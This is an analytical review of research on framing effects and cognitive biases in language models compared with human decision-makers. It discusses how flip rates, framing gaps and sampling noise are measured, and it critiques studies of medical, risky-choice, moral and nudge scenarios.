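Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question the effort to remove human-like biases from models. They argue that biases are not always harmful, because many are shortcuts that work well in the right setting. A doctor may describe a treatment positively because the alternatives are worse, and a patient who responds to that wording is using real information. They also argue that removing biases would not make a model neutral. In their example, a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and can swerve to hit one instead. Removing a bias towards inaction would change what the car does, but neither course is neutral, and someone has to decide which is right. Since a bias can be useful in one setting and harmful in another,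 they argue, choosing which ones to keep is an ethical decision as well as a technical one.

If a model takes the sure programme under the gain wording and gambles under the loss wording, a developer could make it consistent by training it always to take the sure programme or always to gamble. Both models would satisfy description invariance, but they would take very different risks with other people's lives. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested mostly chose the highest expected payoff whatever the wording, which is only one of the attitudes to risk that expected utility theory allows.

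However, Dentella and colleagues report no new experiment, and their argument does not show that less biased models decide worse. The argument is also weakest when the goal is clear and the wording comes from a template. In one of their examples, most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. A doctor who described the two that way might be hinting at which is better, but if the figures came from a database, there would be no reason to prefer either.

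### A rule for counting errors

Changing an answer between two frames is a mistake when both frames state the same facts, the choice of words gives the decision-maker no relevant information, and one option serves the goal of the decision better. If neither option serves it better, a single change is not a mistake, but a pattern of changes can be. For example, a hospital that gives two identical patients different treatments because their forms are worded differently is treating them unequally, even if both treatments are defensible.

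| Case | Is it an error? |
|---|---|
| The answer changes between "200 will be saved" and "400 will die", with the other people left out | Unclear until the test states both numbers |
| A patient trusts a treatment more because an informed doctor described it by survival | No, if the patient doesn't know how the alternatives compare |
| A model rates a treatment lower because software printed "mortality" instead of "survival" | Yes |
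| A model switches between two options that its instructions leave tied | Not in one case, but yes if like cases must get like decisions |
| A model gives the same answer under both wordings, and it is the worse option for the stated goal | Yes, although no answer changed |

A framing test would miss the error in the last row, because it compares a model's answers only with each other. To catch that error, a tester also needs cases where the goal makes one option clearly better.

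## How are consistency and variance measured in people and in models?

A 50-point framing gap and a 35% flip rate measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The 50-point gap in the original disease problem is a difference between two groups of students, with each student answering once. A flip rate is how often the answer changes between two versions of the same case. Experimenters can measure both in people and in models, but people's answers and models' answers vary randomly for different reasons.

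### Gaps, flips and noise

When a decision-maker chooses between a sure option and a gamble, let $p$ be the probability of taking the sure option under the gain wording and $q$ the probability under the loss wording. The last column below gives the value of each measure for a model that takes the sure option in 90% of runs under the gain wording and 40% under the loss wording.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
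|---|---|---|
| Framing gap | $p - q$ | 50 points |
| Flip rate between frames (cross-frame disagreement) | $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$ | 58% |
| Same-frame disagreement | $2p(1-p)$ for gains, $2q(1-q)$ for losses | 18% and 48% |
| Frame consistency | 1 minus the mean absolute difference between $p$ and $q$ | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness | Mean of $\max(p, 1-p)$ over all versions | 0.75 |

The disagreement formulas assume independent answers, which is reasonable for a model when each run starts a new conversation. The paraphrase baseline is the flip rate between two wordings of the same frame. It has no entry here because there is no second wording.

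A between-subjects experiment puts only loose limits on the flip rate. In the disease problem, 72% took the sure programme under the gain wording and 22% under the loss wording. Suppose the two groups were alike, and let $a$ be the share of students who would take the sure programme both times. If the wording changed from gain to loss, 72% − $a$ would switch from the sure programme to the gamble and 22% − $a$ would switch the other way, for a flip rate of 94% − 2$a$. Since $a$ can range from 0 to 22%, the flip rate can range from 50% to 94%. At the low end, half of the students follow the frame and the other half ignore it. At the high end, 72% follow it, 22% do the opposite, and 6% ignore it. The high end is hard to believe, but the published percentages can't rule it out.

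The flip rate is at least the absolute gap and at most the smaller of $p + q$ and $2 - p - q$. When GPT-4.1 saw only the scenario text in the experiment by Chandramouli and Gernand, it took the safe option in every gain-worded run and in 38% of the loss-worded runs, so exactly 62% of gain-loss pairs disagree. But if two separate groups of people each chose the safe option 50% of the time, those percentages would be compatible with nobody changing their answer or with everybody changing it.

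Repeated runs allow an experimenter to separate the frame from the noise. The average of the two same-frame disagreements is $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. Subtracting it from the cross-frame disagreement leaves

$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = p^2 - 2pq + q^2 = (p-q)^2$$

The extra disagreement between frames is therefore the square of the framing gap. In the example, 58% minus 33% is 25%, which is 0.5 squared. A 10-point gap adds only one point of disagreement, so small gaps are hard to see. Over many cases, the extra disagreement is the average of the squared gaps, so opposite shifts do not cancel. A model with a gap of +40 points on half its cases and −40 points on the other half has an average gap of zero but 16 points of extra disagreement.

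The same arithmetic applies to people, so the earlier estimate of how much they waver depends on how the framing effect is spread across participants. Wyszynski and Diederich's online participants had a gap of 11 points and a flip rate of 35%. If 11% of participants always followed the frame and the others ignored it, the frame would account for 11 points of the flip rate and wavering for the other 24, as estimated earlier. If the frame instead shifted every participant's choice probability by exactly 11 points, it would account for only about one point, and wavering for about 34.

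### Scores that average over many cases

Ge and colleagues summarized each model with scores for frame consistency and decisiveness. They also calculated order consistency and prompt consistency. Order consistency is 1 minus the average difference between the highest and lowest $p$ when only the order of the options changes. Prompt consistency uses the same formula when only the kind of explanation requested changes.

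Their formula for frame consistency compares $p$ with $1 - q$ rather than with $q$. This makes sense if the loss version turns every payoff into a loss of the same size, because someone who prefers a gamble as a gain should reject it as a loss. But if $p$ and $q$ refer to the same gamble, a person who takes the less risky option both times scores zero, even though expected utility theory allows that preference. A high score would then partly reflect payoff maximization and would not be directly comparable with consistency on the disease problem, where both versions describe the same outcomes.

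Small samples also lower measured frame consistency. Ge and colleagues ran each prompt ten times. A model that picked at random under both frames would have no framing effect, but its two observed percentages would differ by about 18 points on average. Its measured frame consistency would therefore be about 0.82 instead of 1, and its measured decisiveness about 0.62 instead of 0.5. Ge and colleagues report that using 50 runs made little qualitative difference, probably because most of their models were decisive and so had little noise.

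Ge and colleagues pooled the choices of their 360 human participants into a single distribution, so decisiveness also means something different for people than for models. A group can score 0.6 even if each person in it would always give the same answer, whereas a model with that score is changing its answer from run to run. The models were more decisive than the human group, but this compares how consistently each model repeated its own answer with how much people agreed with one another.

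When the answers are ratings, experimenters need other measures of noise. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of politically contested terms, uses two. One is the range of a model's ratings over five runs of the same prompt. The other is the "contradiction rate", the share of prompts on which those ratings fall on both sides of the neutral midpoint. For one type of prompt with open-text answers, the model Mistral Large had an average range of 0.40 points and a contradiction rate of 2.6%. On multiple-choice questions, switching from one side's terms to the other's moved the average rating of ten models by 0.91 to 0.97 points, depending on the country. Both noise measures tend to grow with the number of runs, so figures from five runs are not comparable with figures from ten.

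When questions have correct answers, average accuracy may hide inconsistency. On *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and instructions to robots, some models had moderate average accuracy but near-zero consistency. They answered a question correctly in one version but wrongly when the framing changed, or when the same framing was reworded. These were open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and they used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the inconsistency. However, strict consistency scores fall quickly as the number of versions grows. A model with an independent 70% chance of answering each version correctly would get all of ten versions right less than 3% of the time.

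### The same probability in seven models

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured both flips between frames and disagreement within a frame in the same experiment. Their benchmark, FRAMEBENCH-HPS, has 240 scenarios divided equally among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. GPT-5 drafted the scenarios, and people selected and edited them. In one, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version states a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version states a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one.

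Each scenario appears with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and three wordings (gain, loss and neutral), which makes 2,880 prompts. The neutral wording gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Because this also names the good outcome, Zhang and colleagues base their main results on the gain and loss wordings. The models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk of the proposed action from 1 to 5.

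Seven models gave complete, valid answers in 6,644 groups, each combining one scenario, one probability and one model. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 groups (32.4%). It switched directly between yes and no in only 42 groups (0.63%).

| Model | Any change of recommendation | Direct yes–no reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
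| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

None of these is among the strongest models now available.

The most common change, in 1,301 groups, was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. Another 681 groups went from "yes" to "uncertain". The loss wording moved the advice one step in the favourable direction in only 129 groups. Random variation alone would not produce changes so heavily weighted towards caution.

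The flip rate depends on which answers the experimenter allows. If Zhang and colleagues had recorded only whether or not the advice was "yes", it would have changed in 11% to 13% of groups, compared with 20% to 22% if they had recorded only whether or not it was "no". These are ranges because the published counts do not divide the 129 unusual changes any further. The 32.4% is therefore not directly comparable with the 35% flip rate from Wyszynski and Diederich, whose participants had to choose between two options. The low rate of direct reversals isn't entirely reassuring, since a user who hears "uncertain" instead of "yes" may well decide not to start a treatment.

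The wording also affected the explanations. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had prompted each response. On a five-point scale, the responses to the loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and gave more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23). The raters agreed only moderately, so these averages are more informative than any single rating.

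### How much of the change was noise?

The 32.4% is based on one response per prompt, so it includes any changes that would have happened with the same frame. To measure those, Zhang and colleagues took 32 of the scenarios, rewrote them in a conversational style, and ran every version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two runs gave different answers 7.1% of the time when the frame was the same and 34.3% of the time when it was different.

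With three possible answers, the excess disagreement is half the sum of the squared shifts in the three probabilities. This reduces to the two-option formula when only two of the answers change in probability, as happens when a model moves between "uncertain" and "no". The excess of 27.2 points corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) shift of 52 points. The models are better described as changing their recommendation almost every time on about a quarter of the cases and rarely on the others, because if they had shifted by about 52 points on every case, they would have disagreed with themselves much more often than 7% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities in every prompt, the change rate fell to about the same-frame level.

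Same-frame disagreement is the lowest possible baseline because the two texts are identical. The experiment has no paraphrase baseline, which would measure how often answers flip between the original and conversational versions of the same frame. Some of the 27 points could therefore come from general sensitivity to wording rather than the frame. The strong tilt towards caution in the main results suggests that the frame accounts for a large part of them.

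Changing to the conversational style barely affected the average flip rate, which went from 36.8% to 34.2% on the same 32 scenarios. The rates for individual models differed more. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the full benchmark (32.6% against 22.8%), but much less often on the conversational prompts (14.1% against 32.0%). The smaller set of scenarios may account for part of this, but it would still be unwise to rank models by one set of templates.

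According to an appendix, all seven models ran at temperature zero. For GPT-5 this is doubtful. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message in which the related model gpt-5-nano rejects a temperature of 0.1 and supports only the default of 1. Another participant lists temperature among the settings that gpt-5-chat-latest, the conversational version, accepts, but the appendix gives the identifier "gpt-5", which is the reasoning model. Other developers have reported the same restriction for GPT-5 itself. Perhaps the request went through software that dropped the setting without an error. GPT-5's 33.4% may therefore include ordinary sampling noise, which can't be subtracted without repeated runs. The other six models have no such restriction. The repeated-run test left out GPT-5, so its 7.1% disagreement shows that the models it covered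 were not fully repeatable even at a nominal temperature of zero.

### Option order and labels

A model's choice can also depend on the position or label of an option. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They ran 50,000 scenarios on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an old and small model. When they swapped the labels so that the list began with "Case 2", the model strongly preferred "Case 1" whatever that case contained. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always answered "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

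In the original experiment, some characteristics appeared more often under one label than the other, so a preference for a label could be mistaken for a preference for young people or pedestrians. After Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several of the moral dimensions.

The same confound can create or hide a framing effect. Consider a model that always answers "A":

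| Position of the sure option | Framing gap | Same-frame disagreement | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0% | Perfectly consistent |
| A for gains, B for losses | 100 points | 0% | Extremely sensitive to the frame |
| Random on every run | 0 | 50% | Undecided |

Randomizing the order of the options keeps order effects from biasing the measured framing gap, and Chandramouli and Gernand did this on every run. But two runs on the same scenario may then use different text, so the spread of their answers mixes order effects with sampling noise. To separate the two, a tester has to run each order several times and report the results by order. The extra runs are worthwhile for conversational models, whose choices depended strongly on which option came first in the experiment by Ge and colleagues. The order made almost no difference to the reasoning models in that experiment.

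### Why 100 runs are not 100 participants

Early experiments on models often treated each run as if it were a person. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, with a description of a medicine given to 100 patients. ChatGPT read either that 70 had improved (the gain version) or that 30 had not (the loss version), then rated from 1 to 7 how effective a hypothetical doctor would consider the medicine. It answered 5 in all 11 new conversations with the gain version and 4 in all 11 with the loss version. About 80 people gave average ratings of 5.2 and 4.6, respectively.

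Measured in rating points, the effect was larger in the model (1.0) than in people (0.6). The usual effect size $d$ can't be used for this comparison because it divides the effect by the spread of the answers. It is roughly 0.85 for the people but infinite for the model, whose answers had no spread. Eleven identical answers also don't prove that a twelfth would match. If the model had a 20% chance of giving some other rating on each run, it would still produce 11 identical answers about 9% of the time.

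ChatGPT was not this uniform on every task. In another part of the experiment, it had to pick a random number between 10 and 20 and then estimate how many books a bartender in Memphis owned. Its estimates in 30 conversations varied almost as much as those of 30 people, perhaps partly because the random number was different each time.

Repeated runs of a model are not equivalent to a sample of people, even if the answers vary widely. An experimenter can use the answers of 100 people to estimate how a population would respond, because the people bring different values, knowledge and readings of the text, while 100 runs show how one model would respond to the same prompt again. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, tested whether sampling produces human-like variation by asking 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's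 ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". "Even Mike can do it" suggests that Mike is not very able, while "only Mike can do it" suggests that he is.

The model rated each sentence 20 times at temperature 1.0 in each of four layouts of the rating scale. It gave every "only" sentence the maximum of 5 on every run, while people's ratings varied and averaged 4.31. On a subset of the sentences, the model's ratings stayed highly stable at every temperature from 0 to 2.0. Brousse and Radpour explain that temperature can only spread out the probabilities the model already assigns, so an answer that starts with nearly all of the probability still comes up almost every time.

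Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran eight models 1,000 times each on a two-player money request game. Each player requests between 11 and 20 shekels and earns a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other. Some models made the same request in more than 98% of sessions, while GPT-3.5's requests varied more than those of the 108 people in the original experiment. All eight models' distributions of requests differed significantly from the human one.

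A popular remedy is to give each run an invented identity. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) combined eight surnames with three titles to create 24 simulated participants, who rated how closely pairs of words were related. No model adequately reproduced the variation between individual people. Only eight people did the word task, so it gives a rough picture of how much people vary, but changing the name in the prompt is a weak substitute for a different person.

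The confusion matters for error bars. If an experiment estimates the average framing gap from $S$ scenarios with $R$ runs per frame, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{scenario}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S R}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{scenario}}$ is how much the true gap varies from one scenario to another, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the noise in one gain-loss pair of runs. Suppose the gap varies by 20 points between scenarios and the model chooses about evenly, which makes $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ about 71 points. With four scenarios and 30 runs per frame, the standard error is 12 points. Increasing the runs to 3,000 reduces it only to 10 points, while using 40 scenarios with 30 runs each reduces it to 4.

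The published intervals differ in which of these uncertainties they include. Chandramouli and Gernand state that their model intervals mainly reflect variation between runs on their particular prompts, whereas their human intervals come from resampling participants. Ge and colleagues simulated new runs for each of their prompts, so their very small p-values provide little evidence about gambles other than the three pairs they used. Zhang and colleagues resampled whole scenarios, so their interval of 30.5% to 34.4% accounts for a different choice of similar scenarios but not for a different choice of models.

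### Which human quantity matches which model quantity?

Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, borrows two terms from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is how stable the results are when the same subject takes the same test again, which is what same-frame disagreement measures. Parallel-forms reliability is how well the results agree across equivalent versions of a prompt, which is what the paraphrase baseline measures. A framing test also compares equivalent versions, but they differ specifically in their framing.

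| Source of variation | In people | In models |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker | Different people | Different models, with no counterpart inside one model |
| Repetition | The same person on another occasion | Another run of the same model on the same text |
| The case | Different scenarios | Different scenarios |
| Wording within a frame | Paraphrases | Paraphrases |
| Presentation | Order of the options | Order and labels of the options |
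| Sampling settings | No counterpart | Temperature and related settings |
| Model version | No close counterpart | Updates to the model |

Scenarios, paraphrases and option orders correspond well between people and models, since an experimenter can give both exactly the same texts. Asking a person again on a second occasion is less like running a model again, because the person may remember the first answer, be tired or have changed their mind, while a new run starts with no memory of the last one. Hey and Orme's participants changed about a quarter of their answers on a second occasion, while the three models in FRAMEBENCH-HPS changed 7.1% between runs. However, the two studies used different questions, and an operator can raise the models' figure by raising the temperature.

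It is reasonable in principle to treat each model as a separate person, but there are few models and they are not independent. Among the leading models that Ge and colleagues tested, the choices of any two reasoning models, or of any two conversational models, correlated above 0.8. Seven models therefore provide much less information about models in general than seven randomly chosen people do about people.

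A model's sampling settings have no human equivalent, because a psychologist can choose the participants and the questionnaire but cannot set how randomly the participants answer. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes 252 ways of simulating the same group of survey respondents, which differ in choices such as the model, the sampling settings and the prompt format, so an experimenter who reports one configuration has reported one of many possible results.

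Updates can also change a model between one run and the next. Before their experiment, Suri and colleagues found that ChatGPT repeatedly failed the Linda problem, in which people judge it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. The day after Suri described this in a widely read social media post, ChatGPT answered correctly.

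## Are language models more sensitive to framing than people?

Some models are more sensitive than people on some tasks. When researchers reworded a medical case, one model's recommendations shifted almost twice as far as physicians' had in earlier research, while another model's didn't shift at all. For choices like the disease problem, models that answer directly seem to shift at least as much as people do, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say how much more. Reasoning models are the most disputed case, because two 2026 studies appear to have opposite results.

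### A treatment described by survival or by mortality

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, used clinical cases to test GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro for ten cognitive biases. In a case about lung cancer surgery, GPT-4 recommended the operation in 75% of responses when given survival statistics and in 12% when given mortality statistics, a gap of 63 percentage points. The gap was 34 points among physicians who answered a similar case in earlier research, according to a news report on the study, *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025).

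Wang and Redelmeier took the human figures from those earlier studies, so differences between the cases could explain part of the gap between people and the model. To imitate a survey, they used system prompts that told the model to answer as one of 500 invented clinicians, who varied in specialty, experience, gender and location. These details had little effect on the size of the biases, which suggests that the 500 clinicians are closer to 500 runs of one model than to 500 people. The choice of model mattered much more. Petrova reports that Gemini showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case, and that on some other tests its answers moved in the opposite direction to people's.

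GPT-4 did better than clinicians on one of the ten biases, base-rate neglect. People often forget to consider how common a disease is when they interpret a positive test. GPT-4 corrected for false positives in 94% of responses to one version of the case and 93% to the other. This problem has an answer that can be calculated, unlike the question of whether a patient should have surgery.

### Six models and 198 students

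Chandramouli and Gernand gave models and people some of the same gain-loss choices. Each of their four scenarios puts 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the gamble saves all or none. The gamble's chance of success is one in three in the outbreak and the storm, and somewhere between 10% and 50% in the other two.

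The models made 11,519 choices in total. In the main comparison, each model saw a gain version and a loss version of every scenario, either with no further information or after reading up to two, three or four "cards" with facts about the options.

| Model | Chose the safe option, no cards (gain / loss) | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
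| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

With no cards, five of the six gaps are larger than the gap of just under 30 points that the Many Labs replications found in people. But a gap of 60 points in a model doesn't mean that the wording affects it twice as strongly as it affects a person. About two thirds of the students in the experiment by She and colleagues made the same choice both times, and people like them reduce a group's gap. A single model doesn't have this mix of preferences, so a frame that affects it about as much as it affects a susceptible person can still produce a much larger gap.

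The 198 students, all from Penn State, saw each scenario in only one version. The outbreak and the fund always came first, framed as gains, and the storm and the wildfire came last, framed as losses. Students chose how many cards to open, up to four. When they opened none or one, they took the safe option in 69% of the gain decisions and 49% of the loss decisions, a difference of just over 19 points (95% interval 8 to 30).

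Topic, order or fatigue could explain part of that difference. Students opened at most one card in 28% of the gain decisions but 54% of the loss decisions, so the two sets of decisions probably differ in who made them and how much effort they took. Across all 792 decisions, the figures are 67% and 56%, a difference of 11 points. This comparison avoids the problem that students chose how many cards to open, but topic and order could still affect it.

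Chandramouli and Gernand don't compare the sizes directly for these reasons, but a rough comparison is possible because the models also answered the four texts that the students saw, with each topic framed as a gain or a loss just as it was for the students. On those texts, with no cards, every model had a gap of at least 23 points. The interval for the students' gap reaches 30 points, so the least sensitive model may have been no more sensitive than the students. Llama 4 Maverick was almost certainly more sensitive than the students, since its average gap of 79 points across these texts and their mirrored versions implies a gap of well over 50 on these texts alone.

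With cards, however, two of the models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, had gaps of only 0 to 2 points on the students' four texts. Among students who opened all four cards, the gap was 6 points, with an interval from −6 to 17. So there is no sign that these two models were more sensitive to framing than the students once both had read more about the options.

The exact wording also matters. Two paraphrases of each scenario kept the same numbers and frame, but with no cards, a model's gap could still differ between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The students read only the original wording. With different wording, some models might have looked much closer to the students, or much further away.

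### The effect of more information

All six gaps were smaller with two cards than with none. The facts on the cards may have weakened the framing effect, but other differences between the conditions could also explain the result. The format of the conversation changed, because the model answered in one turn when there were no cards but chose what to read before answering when there were. The cards also described the outcomes again. The "Benefits" card listed what each option would keep and the "Worst case" card listed what it would lose, so a model that opened both had seen both frames.

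The third explanation is that most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, such as delays, side effects and the consequences of failure. The models favoured the cards that stressed the gamble's risks, opening "Worst case" in at least 90% of runs at the three- and four-card limits. These facts may lead a model that gambles under the loss wording to switch to the safe option, even if it remains just as sensitive to the wording. That seems to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over all versions of the scenarios, its gap fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 with four. But in a regression on the same runs, the loss wording divided its odds of choosing the safe option by about eight, both with no cards and with four. The gap in points shrank because the model nearly always chose the safe option with four cards, so the wording could change few of its choices.

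GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit any of these explanations. Under the loss wording, it chose the safe option 60% of the time with two cards and 34% with four, although the additional cards mostly supported that option. Qwen3's gap also grew, from 2 points to 10. More context can evidently increase a model's framing effect, and nobody has explained why.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from one text, the mirrored version of the outbreak scenario, which says that "400 people will die for certain". With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs on that text and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% on every other text. Without the outbreak scenario, GPT-4.1's gap with cards was 0 to 1 point and GPT-4o's was 1 to 3 points.

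This text closely resembles the disease problem, which the models may know from their training data. They may also have reacted to the mention of deaths, which the gain version implies but does not state. Either way, the disease problem is a poor choice for comparing models with people, although it has the best human baseline.

### Gambling to win and gambling to avoid a loss

Ge and colleagues concluded that conversational models were highly sensitive to gain-loss framing, while the 360 people who faced the same gambles were much less so and looked more like the reasoning models. But the two versions of each gamble differ in more than their wording, because the player stands to win the amounts shown in one and lose them in the other. The result therefore may not show that conversational models are more sensitive to framing than people.

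| First option | Second option | Better on average, to win | Better on average, to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | First (33 against 32.64) | Second |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | First (4,000 against 3,500) | Second |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | Second (0.80 against 0.70) | First |

Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so description invariance doesn't require the same choice in both versions. Someone who always wants the best average result should switch options between the two versions in all three pairs. The score for frame consistency rewards this switching, because it compares how often a player takes an option to win with how often the player rejects it to lose. So when the reasoning models score as insensitive to the frame, they have picked the better average in both versions. For the second pair, four imaginary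 players would score as follows.

| Player | Takes the 80% gamble to win | Takes the 80% gamble to lose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better average | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Follows prospect theory: sure gain, risky loss | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always avoids the gamble | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A group that splits evenly both times | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The second player shows the pattern behind the disease problem and still gets full marks, so this score can't detect the classic framing effect.

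The last row probably helps explain why people looked so consistent. When Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to the pooled human choices, they found that people chose almost at random between losses, although the estimate is very uncertain. A group that splits evenly when choosing between losses can't score below 0.5 on any pair. Conversational models were more decisive, so their scores could fall to zero. If Ge and colleagues calculated the score separately for each order of the options, as their definition suggests, a model that always picks the first option scores zero on every pair. The conversational models' choices depended strongly on the order, so part of their apparent sensitivity to framing may be sensitivity to position.

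The experiment is more informative about how people and models handle risk in general. The choices of the leading reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who always picks the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. Ge and colleagues think the human figure is this low because they chose gambles that bring out departures from this rule. No leading model closely matched people's choices, and the highest correlation was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

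### Answering "no" to both questions

The clearest case of models being more sensitive to framing than people comes from moral dilemmas, not from choices framed as gains or losses. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. A second study, with 474 people, replicated the main finding, and a third, with 491, used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

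Suppose someone is deciding whether to report a friend's misconduct. They could ask "Should I report it?" or "Should I keep quiet?" The options are the same, so an adviser who says no to the first question should say yes to the second. But most of the models leaned towards "no" on both versions of such questions, so their advice changed with the wording. People did not show this bias. Cheung and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that GPT-4o did not show it either.

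A model that prefers the word "no" shows a framing effect, since only the description changes, but this probably has little to do with framing effects in people. It resembles the models Oh and Demberg found that preferred one label over another, whatever the label stood for.

The models also had a stronger preference for inaction, known as omission bias, than people did. This isn't a framing effect, because acting and not acting are different options, but it is easy to confuse with the bias towards answering "no". When a question asks whether to act, "no" means not acting, so both biases push the model towards the same answer. When it asks whether to hold back, "no" means acting, so the biases oppose each other. An experiment that asked only whether to act would overestimate how much the model favours inaction.

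Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that both biases probably come from this step. This differs from the hypothesis that models picked up human biases along with human language, but each explanation could be right about different biases. If the preference for "no" comes from fine-tuning, developers may be able to change it without changing the model's original training text, and there is less reason to expect models from different companies to share it.

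### Defaults and suggestions

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested eight models as agents, which take several steps and use tools to reach a goal. They adapted a game that Callaway and colleagues had run with people. The player sees several baskets, spends points to reveal how many of each prize a basket holds, and then picks a basket. Some prizes are worth much more than others, and the game sometimes steers the player towards one basket.

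In one version, the game offers a default basket before the player has revealed anything. People ended up with that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it essentially every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it 89% to 91% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people.

People and models differed more in how they responded to suggestions. When the game recommended a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time and models took it 62% to 99% of the time. When the recommendation came after the player had chosen, people switched 34% of the time. Most models switched more often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched 13% and 15% of the time.

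The results were also mixed when the game made one row of information cheaper to reveal. People started with that row 81% of the time. Three models did so more often, at 88% to 98%, and most of the others less often. But when the cheap row concerned a prize that was hardly worth checking, people were less likely than any of the models to start there.

These interventions all change more than the wording. Accepting the default saves the cost of looking, and each suggestion reveals one number for free. A player can sensibly respond to both, so a stronger response isn't necessarily a worse one. The default was always the basket with the most prizes in total. People earned 161 points when they weren't offered the default and 175 when they were, while the models that always accepted it earned nearly 180.

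The early suggestions were less helpful because the game picked the basket at random. Without suggestions, GPT-4o and people both earned 171 points. With early suggestions, people earned 172, but no model earned more than 159. GPT-4o therefore lost at least 12 points while people lost none, which is better evidence of a harmful sensitivity than the acceptance rates are.

### Which of these comparisons hold up?

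| Comparison | Human data | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer surgery, Wang and Redelmeier | Earlier studies of physicians with a similar case | GPT-4 probably exceeded physicians; Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no effect |
| Safe option or gamble, Chandramouli and Gernand | 198 students, each topic in one frame | Without cards, the models matched or exceeded students; with cards, two of them showed no excess |
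| Winning and losing gambles, Ge and colleagues | 360 people, same gambles | No comparison of framing effects, because the outcomes differ |
| "Yes" and "no" questions, Cheung and colleagues | Samples of 285 to 491, similar dilemmas | Most models exceeded people |
| Defaults and suggestions, Cherep and colleagues | Earlier players of the same game | Models exceeded people for early suggestions; results for the rest were mixed |

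The advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues isn't in the table because it had no human decision-makers, so nobody knows how often people would change their advice on the same 240 scenarios. But we can still roughly compare when the effect appears. The models rated the proposed action as riskier under the loss wording, and the difference shrank as success became more likely, from 0.54 points on a five-point scale at a 20% chance of success to 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%.

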